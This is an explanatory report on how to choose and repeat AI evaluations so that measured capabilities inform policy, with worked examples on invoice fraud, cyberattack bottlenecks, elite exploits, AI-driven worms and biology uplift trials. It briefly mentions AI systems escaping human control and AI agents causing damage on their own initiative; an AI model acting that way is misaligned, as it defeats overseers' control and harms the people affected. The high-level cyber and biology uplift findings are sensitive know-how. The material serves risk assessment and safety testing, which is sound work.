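# Choosing evaluations that track an AI risk over time, and using the measurements in policy

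## What evaluations measure and how that differs from risk

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Companies that build large AI models run evaluations before they release a new one, and some governments have set up institutes to run their own. Officials who read the results usually also want to know how much harm a system may lead to and how quickly that is changing. A test score provides only part of that answer, often a small part.

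The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to every model and scored the same way each time. It might contain a few hundred virology questions, or a few dozen programs that each have a security flaw. Most benchmarks measure capability, meaning what a model can do when someone uses it well. Propensity is what a model tends to do without anyone pushing it. A model may be able to delete a company's backups but hardly ever do so unasked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that capability tests help to assess a hazard, while propensity tests help to judge how likely the system is to act on it.

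A hazard is a source of potential harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad, so a delayed product launch counts as a risk. They prefer the narrower definition in the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns harm to people and is the useful one for public policy.

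A model therefore has no fixed amount of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, notes that risk can change with the conditions of deployment even if nobody alters the model. For example, a model has the same benchmark scores whether it is offered through a monitored online service or as a free download, but the likelihood of misuse may be quite different.

### The risk equation

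Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as harm arising from a sequence of events, and calculate it as a product of three terms:

risk = how often the sequence starts × the probability that it runs to completion × the harm if it does

In invoice fraud, for example, a criminal poses as a supplier and emails a bookkeeper, tricks them into typing a password into a fake web page, then logs in to the firm's accounts and diverts a payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminals each try this 50 times a year. One attempt in ten yields a password, one password in five gets past the firm's login checks, and one login in four ends in a stolen payment, with an average loss of $40,000. Each rate counts only the attempts that passed the previous step, so multiplying the rates gives the chance that an attempt succeeds: 0.10 ×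 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5%. At that rate, the 10,000 attempts lead to an expected 50 thefts and $2 million in losses a year.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on writing persuasive emails and finds it far better than its predecessor. If criminals adopt it and bookkeepers fall for the emails twice as often, the first probability rises to 0.20 and the yearly loss to $4 million. The test scored emails but did not observe bookkeepers, so it supports only part of that inference. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used the example of AI-written phishing to argue that evaluators must account for users' behaviour.

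The test doesn't measure the remaining terms. If the model makes emails so cheap that each criminal sends five times as many at the old quality, the loss reaches $10 million, but the persuasion score doesn't change. If firms tighten their login checks and halve the second probability, the $4 million loss falls back to $2 million, but the score stays as high as before. This is why Murray and colleagues call capabilities only the source of the risk, and they add that benchmarks are only a proxy for capabilities.

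*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how loosely an evaluation can track a risk. A tester wants to know whether a model can discover new security flaws, and gives it a program with a hidden flaw. If the program was in the model's training data, the model may recall the solution. If it wasn't, a model with internet access may look up the flaw. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. The same score could therefore reflect memory, search or discovery, and only discovery is relevant to the original worry.

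Models with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

In fraud, the equation's first term measures how often people start the sequence. When an AI agent does damage on its own initiative, the agent starts it, so a propensity test helps estimate the frequency term and a capability test helps estimate the probability of completion. The product of the equation is an average, so it hides how losses are distributed. A thousand thefts of $1,000 each year and a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss both average $1 million a year, but few governments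 would prepare for them in the same way. Murray and colleagues therefore use more detailed models than the three-term version to report the probability that damage exceeds a given sum.

### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Someone who asks "How risky is this model?" could want any of several numbers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues separate inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, after safeguards are in place. These numbers can differ widely, as the invoice-fraud figures show, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

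| Quantity | Invoice-fraud example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk, before safeguards | $4 million a year with the new model in criminals' hands | Capability tests for the steps AI affects, plus data on criminals, defences and losses |
| Marginal risk | $2 million a year more than criminals would steal without the model | A comparison of people using the model with people using existing tools |
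| Residual risk | $2.5 million a year in total, if safeguards deny the model's help to three criminals in four | Attempts to break the safeguards of the model as released |

The categories overlap. In the example, the marginal risk remaining after safeguards is $0.5 million, and a developer could truthfully report either that figure or the $2.5 million.

A capability test alone cannot measure marginal risk. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that such a test may show that a model provides certain information without showing how easily anyone could find it elsewhere. Measuring what the model adds requires a study of uplift, which is how much using AI improves a person's or group's performance. To measure residual risk, the tester has to act as an attacker. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains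 that established safety practice assigns this duty to a named "risk owner".

Developers increasingly favour measuring marginal risk, and Williams and colleagues think this is generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, so comparing the risk in two situations is easier than estimating the absolute probability in either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the marginal measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattack. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, there is little existing risk to compare against.

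An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, which can be the technology of 2023, a company's previous model, or whatever competitors already sell. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each developer compares its model with the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if ten successive releases each increase the risk by 10%, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original.

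Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival already offers the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards, keeping their own safeguards high does little to reduce total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards, and that lowering safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if risk does not grow with the number of users and two models together are no more dangerous than one. The companies' reasoning is plausible for a skilled attacker who needs only one model and can already get it, but it fails for harms such as bad health advice, which increase with every additional user.

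### What repeated measurement adds

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system and calls repeat evaluations essential for governments to review and adapt their response. A ministry can plan almost nothing from a single score of 30% on a set of hacking tasks, because it cannot tell whether last year's models scored 5% or 29%.

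A second measurement shows which way a capability is changing and how fast. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. (Task length measured this way is the basis of the "time horizon", which has its own problems.) The two figures together show a roughly threefold rise in a year, whereas the half-hour figure alone would have suggested only a modestly capable assistant.

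Measuring how fast a capability is improving lets a government estimate its warning time, the interval before the capability reaches a level of concern. Suppose three tests at six-month intervals give scores of 10%, 20% and 30%, and specialists expect serious trouble at 50%. If scores keep rising at the same pace, the government has a year. Whether that is enough depends on how fast it can act. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, fourteen months later, not counting the years of drafting. A government working at that speed would be late. The one-year estimate assumes that the pace stays steady and that the three scores are comparable.

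Even a rough trend eases what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench useless rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but they may leave the public exposed if they wait for it. A trend lets them prepare a policy early and delay adopting it until the measurements justify it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Capability tests are leading indicators because their results can change before any harm occurs. Under Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company monitors its most capable models for "leading indicators of high-risk capabilities" and assesses a model more deeply when it finds them. Early signals that are easy to obtain are attractive because direct studies are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that large experiments with human participants can take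 months while models advance from week to week, and calls for benchmarks chosen for how well they predict the results of these experiments.

Recorded harm is a lagging indicator. The best-known count comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). That is growth of more than 50% a year, and *The Watchtower Imperative* considers the figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. The counts alone are not enough to support its view that the rise is a sign of deployment outrunning safety work. They come from two incident databases, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, and cover incidents ranging from harmful speech to consumer fraud. Rapid growth in the number of users, or in press attention, would produce the same increase without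 any model becoming more dangerous.

The lagging indicator gives almost no warning of rare disasters. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, but the bound is loose. Twenty years without an event are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as about one in seven. The calculation also assumes that the chance stayed constant, whereas governments fear that AI will change it.

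Harm records are nonetheless the only way to check whether the leading indicators predict harm. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and the loss figures do not change, its makers should review it. Gailmard, Spence and Ho, in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, argue that systematic reporting would let regulators see what is happening instead of guessing about potential risks. Such data is still scarce. A review by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, found repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor incidents and conduct field studies once AI systems are in use.

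### Who runs the tests and who uses them

Developers run most evaluations. They get access to a model first and know the most about how they built it, but they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute test some models before and after release, and can draw on security information that private testers lack. Independent evaluators include Pattern Labs, the firm where Gekker and colleagues work. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for any outside tester to certify a system as safe.

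A developer uses evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A regulator may use them to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and must also decide how much testing to demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that EU law requires the regulator to weigh what an evaluation reveals about a risk against the burden it places on the developer.

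A test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to a release that nobody would otherwise have approved. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test needlessly restricts useful models and can lead people to distrust the test when a real danger appears. They therefore advise evaluators to identify the decision that depends on a test before building it.

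## From a policy decision to the capabilities worth testing

Gekker and colleagues turn this advice into a four-step procedure. An evaluator names the decision, describes the relevant threats, works out which capabilities those threats depend on, and sets the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. They developed the procedure through work on cybersecurity but believe it applies to other dangers too.

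### An insider at an infrastructure operator

In the running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official fears that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure, such as power stations or waterworks.

Naming the decision includes settling who will use the result and how. A test that automatically blocks a release needs a clear pass mark, whereas specialists can interpret more detailed and ambiguous results. Gekker and colleagues assume that specialists will study the results before anyone decides. They also assume that the official cares only about the coming year and infrastructure in his or her own jurisdiction. These limits save work later because, for instance, nobody needs to test for attacks on nuclear plants if the state has none.

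The evaluator then describes the threat, first broadly and then in detail. Gekker and colleagues use "threat model" to mean a category of danger, such as developers without a security background building attack tools with AI. A risk scenario is a specific path to harm within that category, with a particular kind of attacker, target and time frame. In the example, every type of critical infrastructure is a target, but the only attackers of concern are insiders, meaning developers who work for the operators.

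That assumption rules out several tests. Insiders can already program and know something about the systems, so help with either adds little. They also have little need to research the target from outside. But they lack skill in carrying out a cyberattack, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test lateral movement, using control of one computer to reach more important ones on the same network. The attacker must also keep the ability to run malicious code along the way.

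The last step is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an agreed response. The threshold must account for the network's defences, because malicious code that basic security software stops would probably do no damage on a monitored network. In the example, an AI system reaches the threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. The test network can run security products that meet the state's certification rules and that operators already use or will install within the year.

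The resulting test is narrow and suits this decision better than it suits other decisions. For example, a foreign hacking group may already be good at lateral movement but need help breaking in, so a low score would give little reassurance about that group.

Gekker and colleagues offer the 10% figure as a working assumption. Whether it is sensible depends on how many tries an insider gets. If failures go unnoticed and each try has an independent 10% chance of success, an insider who tries seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the chance stays at 10%. Before choosing the number, the official would need to know how well operators detect failed attacks.

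### Which capabilities are critical

Most threats require several capabilities, and evaluators rarely have the time to test them all equally well. Gekker and colleagues give priority to those that would make a critical difference to an attacker's ability to cause harm. They list three kinds:

- bottlenecks, the steps that most limit whether harm occurs;
- the hardest parts of the attacker's work;
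- capabilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

In the invoice fraud described earlier, only one email in ten yields a password, so persuading the bookkeeper is the bottleneck. Getting past the firm's login checks may take the most technical skill. Producing emails cheaply lets the fraud scale, and an evaluator who tested only for bottlenecks would miss that danger.

Evaluators must also decide how broadly to define a capability. Finding security flaws could count as one capability or as a dozen, one for each type of flaw. Gekker and colleagues recommend whichever definition is efficient to test and fits the policy decision.

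### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a capability threshold. It must be reasonably convenient to measure. It must correspond closely to the threat, so that someone can explain why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. Specialists who see the results should also be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

They consider the last requirement crucial. An earlier account of the procedure, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* by Irregular (the current name of Pattern Labs), explains that disagreements do less damage while people are designing a test than after the results arrive. By then, a developer may have a product waiting for release and therefore a strong interest in interpreting the results a particular way.

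Many companies' thresholds are too vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, has collected its members' thresholds for cyberattack. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and one of Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker of low to medium skill. The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what such words mean. Two competent specialists could disagree about whether the same test showed meaningful uplift. A threshold such as a 10% success rate on a specified network would leave less room for disagreement.

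A precise number can also be hard to connect to the risk. Whether a model solves 30 of 40 hacking puzzles is easy to measure and leaves no room for dispute, but it may be hard to explain why solving the thirtieth makes an attack more likely. Evaluators usually address this by choosing tasks that resemble the step where real attackers get stuck, which requires knowing what that step is.

### Finding the bottlenecks

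Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in the records of past attacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's wider data on cyber incidents. They chose seven types of attack to study, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

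The 12,000 attempts show what attackers want from AI, which may differ from what holds them back. To find the bottlenecks, the team drew up a list of candidates from detailed reconstructions of past breaches, then checked it with a survey. Ten of Google's offensive security experts assessed 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, and at least one colleague reviewed every estimate.

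Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks with a bottleneck here (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Builds the malicious code | 9 | 36% |
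| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run the code | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 5 | 18% |

Weaponisation and reconnaissance stand out. Excluding a single attack, SolarWinds, lowers the figure for the final phase from 18% to 11%.

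AI cannot save an attacker more on a phase than that phase costs. If AI made weaponisation free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. That saving would be useful to a well-funded group, but the same help might make an attack possible for someone who cannot write malware. The survey cannot distinguish these cases, because its estimates are for a Google expert who can complete every phase. Evaluators also still have to choose a scenario. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks, but it hardly matters to Gekker and colleagues' insider, who already works for the target.

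Rodriguez and colleagues then assembled 50 hacking challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that later systems have far surpassed, solved 11 of them. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection but only 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. The team concluded that evaluators were neglecting the ability to avoid detection and to keep access to a compromised system.

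The survey gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Rodriguez and colleagues link these skills mainly to installation and to command and control, which together took about a tenth of an attack's resources. Evasion also matters when attackers write malware, so the neglect may still be a problem. But a high score in a phase that takes few resources is weaker evidence of danger than the same score in a phase that takes many.

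### Why GovAI chose "elite exploits"

Some attacks have one step that most would-be attackers can't do. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, looked for such a step in a single scenario. They studied worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

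They concluded that the main bottleneck is developing what they call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An elite exploit must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run any program remotely, give at least administrator-level control, and work on more than ten million systems. Together, these features let a worm spread quickly and do serious damage on each machine.

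Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including an elite exploit known as EternalBlue. The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue in May, and the NotPetya worm used it in June. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the historical data they examined. Prices also support their argument. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, while the component that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000.

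The accident also shows that the remaining work is not trivial. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but amateurs launched no comparable attack in the months before most users updated their software. Even the North Korean state hackers behind WannaCry made many errors in its code.

Halstead and Righetti's own estimates show why they would still test for elite exploits first. They give a lone professional hacker a 0.1% chance of developing one within a year, and an 8% chance of completing the rest of the worm if the exploit is already available. The chance of doing both is:

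0.001 × 0.08 = 0.00008, or 0.008%

They then imagine a study which finds that AI enables a quarter of such hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Raising the chance of developing the exploit from 0.1% to 25% makes a complete worm 250 times more likely, with a 2% chance. If AI instead made every other task effortless but gave no help with the exploit, the chance of a complete worm would reach only 0.1%. A test of general malware writing could therefore show a large improvement while this risk remained small. Halstead and Righetti recommend that companies test for elite exploits, which they estimate could add billions of dollars a year to the expected damage from worms.

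This reasoning depends heavily on the 8%. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster estimated 7%, but the median expert estimated about 0%. If the experts are right, an elite exploit alone would hardly help a lone hacker, and evaluators should test the rest of the work too. Only four experts answered that round, so their view is weak evidence. Halstead and Righetti add that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks as well, since all of them draw on general coding ability. Evaluators can check this by giving a model a ready-made exploit in an isolated network and asking it to build the rest.

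Choosing a narrow target has already proved informative, because a test that measured only the discovery of security flaws would have missed a jump in models' ability to exploit them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, but when asked to write exploits for flaws it had found, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced working exploits for the same flaws 181 times.

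It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed GovAI's threshold. None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed had all four elite features. One gave complete remote control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but too few machines use FreeBSD for it to qualify. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an unrestricted version of Mythos would meet the bar. Settling the question would take a study in which moderately skilled hackers worked full-time for three months. The threshold is clearly worded and closely tied to the threat, but inconvenient to measure.

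A bottleneck can also matter less if attackers find a way around it. Halstead and Righetti mention, but did not study, worms that combine many weaker exploits, worms that rely on users to click on something, and worms that rewrite their own code as they spread. The third possibility became less speculative a few months into 2026, when *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a prototype that uses an AI model to work out how to attack each new machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. The prototype turned newly published information about flaws into working exploits. A worm like this might spread widely without any elite exploit, so a government that tested only for elite exploits could miss it.

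### Testing what policymakers can act on

All of these methods start from an attacker. RAND, an American think tank that runs evaluations mainly for policymakers, also considers how policymakers will respond to the results. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on behalf of RAND's evaluation team, Wei advises evaluators to ask whether demonstrating a capability would lead policymakers to pay attention and act. Policymakers need to care about the danger and have some way to respond to it, such as existing export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei accepts that evaluators may therefore test capabilities that are not the most concerning in isolation.

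There is a good case for this advice. If two tests cost the same and only one could lead a ministry to change a rule, that test is usually the better choice, even if the other covers a somewhat worse danger. Economists call the underlying idea the value of information. The advice also fits Gekker and colleagues' first step, since a test that isn't tied to a decision has no obvious pass mark.

This advice could steer measurement towards familiar risks. Governments tend to have laws and treaties for harms they have already faced. If evaluators choose tests to match, they will run few tests for unfamiliar dangers, so officials will see little evidence of those dangers and have little reason to become concerned. An AI system escaping human control is likely to be neglected in this way, because it has no close precedent and few established policy tools. Wei partly allows for this by saying that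 evaluators can also point to promising new policies, but that helps more when officials already care about a danger and lack a tool than when they have not yet taken the danger seriously. The advice therefore works better for choosing among tests of a recognised threat than for deciding which threats to test.

### The pull of past attacks

Researchers can favour familiar risks even when they are not trying to please policymakers. The research organisation SaferAI built nine detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, choosing from a very large number of combinations of attacker, target and method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) says that the team favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, such as ransomware attacks on companies.

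They also removed scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure, which hobbyists are generally unable to do. But AI might give them that ability. The official described by Gekker and colleagues worries about a similar case, in which people without security skills attack infrastructure with a model's help. A filter based on what attackers can do today may remove the scenarios in which AI would make the most difference.

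The SaferAI team relied on history because past attacks provide data on how often criminals try something and how much it costs the victims. If nobody has ever attempted a type of attack, the starting frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero. The modeller must then invent an absolute number of attacks, which is much harder than estimating a percentage increase. The team concedes that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. The general methodology by Murray and colleagues, which the cyber study applies, recommends looking for scenarios that used to be impossible, but the cyber study's four published selection principles do not include this.

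Rodriguez and colleagues also prioritized common attacks, and Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because of WannaCry and NotPetya. Such studies all draw on the historical record, so their agreement about what to test is weaker evidence than it looks.

Policymakers can correct for this and still use historical evidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies begin with the most severe outcomes, work out how AI could contribute to them, and revise their threat models as attackers try new techniques. A government could also reserve part of its testing budget for severe scenarios that have no precedent, choosing those in which a lack of skill seems to be the main obstacle to an attack. These tests would not require a historical attack rate. For example, evaluators could give hobbyists an AI system and a replica of a water plant's control network, and measure how far they get.

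## Choosing the kind of test

Evaluators who know which capability to test still have to decide how to test it. The insider in the earlier example needs help moving from one computer to others on a network. To test whether a model can provide that help, an evaluator could give it multiple-choice questions about network security, ask it to explain how an intruder would proceed, let it attack a simulated network, or give it to software developers and see how far they get with its help. The methods later in this list are closer to a real attack but take more work.

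RAND arranges these methods on a ladder. As Wei describes it, multiple-choice benchmarks are at the bottom, followed by open-ended questions and then long tasks that a model completes largely on its own. At the top are human uplift studies, usually randomised trials of people with and without AI. Methods higher on the ladder are more realistic but require more money, time and expertise. Simulated networks and expert red-teaming are also common, but have no rungs of their own. A simulated network is an elaborate kind of long task. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model do specific harmful things, which is also the usual way to test its safeguards.

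| Method | How often evaluators can repeat it | What makes it go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | For every new model | Models approach the maximum score, or learn the answers in training |
| Open-ended questions | For every new model, if someone can grade the answers | The same, and a change of grader breaks the series |
| Long tasks | For every major model, with some upkeep | Models solve all the tasks, or the software ages |
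| Simulated networks | For major models, with more upkeep | The simulated defences fall behind real ones |
| Expert red-teaming | For selected releases | The developer changes the model or its safeguards |
| Trials with people | Perhaps twice a year | Better models appear, or people get better at using them |

A benchmark gives comparable scores over time until models master it. Results from red-teaming and trials concern particular models, so they quickly become obsolete, as Murray and colleagues note. For example, a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 took eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

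The ladder fits the cost of repeating a test better than the cost of creating one. METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions near the bottom of the ladder, cost $2.9 million, and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. But running a finished benchmark on another model takes little more than computing time, while another trial needs new participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which recruiters invited more than 7,000 people. About 2,000 registered, and after manual vetting the study had 527 usable teams.

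Question-and-answer tests are good at ruling out a danger. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one, so a low score is reassuring if the tester has tried hard to bring out the model's ability. A high score is much harder to interpret. METR notes that developers could use biology benchmarks to help dismiss the risk while models did worse than experts, but that models now beat experts on most of them. Irregular says question-and-answer tests are usually not enough to judge offensive cyber skills, though they can show specific knowledge and how often a model refuses to help.

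### How SaferAI chose two cyber benchmarks

SaferAI wanted its nine cyberattack models to work for any AI system, including future ones, so it needed tests that were cheap to repeat. Murray and colleagues examined 24 cyber benchmarks against six criteria:

- The benchmark must be unsaturated, with the best models well below the maximum score. Otherwise it can't distinguish today's models from more capable successors.
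- The field must accept it. The team used citations and appearances on influential leaderboards as signs that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.
- Its tasks must be relevant to steps in the attack, in the judgement of cybersecurity experts.
- The scoring must be fixed. If another AI model grades the answers, replacing the grader makes old and new scores incomparable.
- The tasks must be realistic and substantial. An expert can picture what an attacker would do with a model that exploits a real flaw, but can hardly do this for hundreds of quiz answers.
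- The tasks must be rankable by difficulty, because SaferAI treats the hardest task a model can solve as a summary of its ability.

Most of the 24 benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or AI graders. The team kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, covering areas such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders for reporting them, and a model must detect, exploit or patch each one.

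Neither Cybench nor BountyBench is a perfect fit. Cybench ranks its puzzles by how long the fastest human team took, so a merely tedious puzzle can look hard. Irregular warns that many competition puzzles are more like riddles than real attacks. BountyBench had no reliable difficulty ranking, and the size of the reward was a poor guide. The team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the lists, and asked an expert to check a sample.

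Cybench was already ceasing to meet the first criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of its tasks, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60% by the end of that year. Wide acceptance also has a drawback, because solutions to well-known public tasks are the most likely to end up in training data.

The most serious loss was social engineering, or tricking people into giving attackers what they need. Phishing is central to two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, but neither benchmark measures it. Murray and colleagues had to assume that a model's skill at hacking tasks gives some indication of its skill at deceiving people, which they list as a limitation. For the invoice fraud described earlier, this would mean using how well the model cracks codes to estimate how many bookkeepers fall for an email.

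The criteria make this gap likely. Persuasion succeeds only if a person responds, so a test needs either human subjects or an AI model to play the victim. Human subjects are expensive, and using a model conflicts with fixed scoring. A government worried mainly about fraud would do better to pay for a small study with people than to wait for a benchmark that meets all six criteria.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

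The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kinds of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

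Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the middle three. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them any biology. They could try each task as often as they liked, but were given only a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

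Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

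Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded also did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pools all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, it makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task look unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

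The trial did not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and practised the steps separately. They also used AI only during sessions.

### Why question-based tests suggested more

Benchmarks had given a very different impression of the same generation of models. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

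Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use that ability on a computer. They gave people eight sets of biology problems to solve with or without models similar to those in the laboratory trial. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5, which is fairer to compare with the laboratory results.

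| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| All eight computer-based sets, novices | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.5 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

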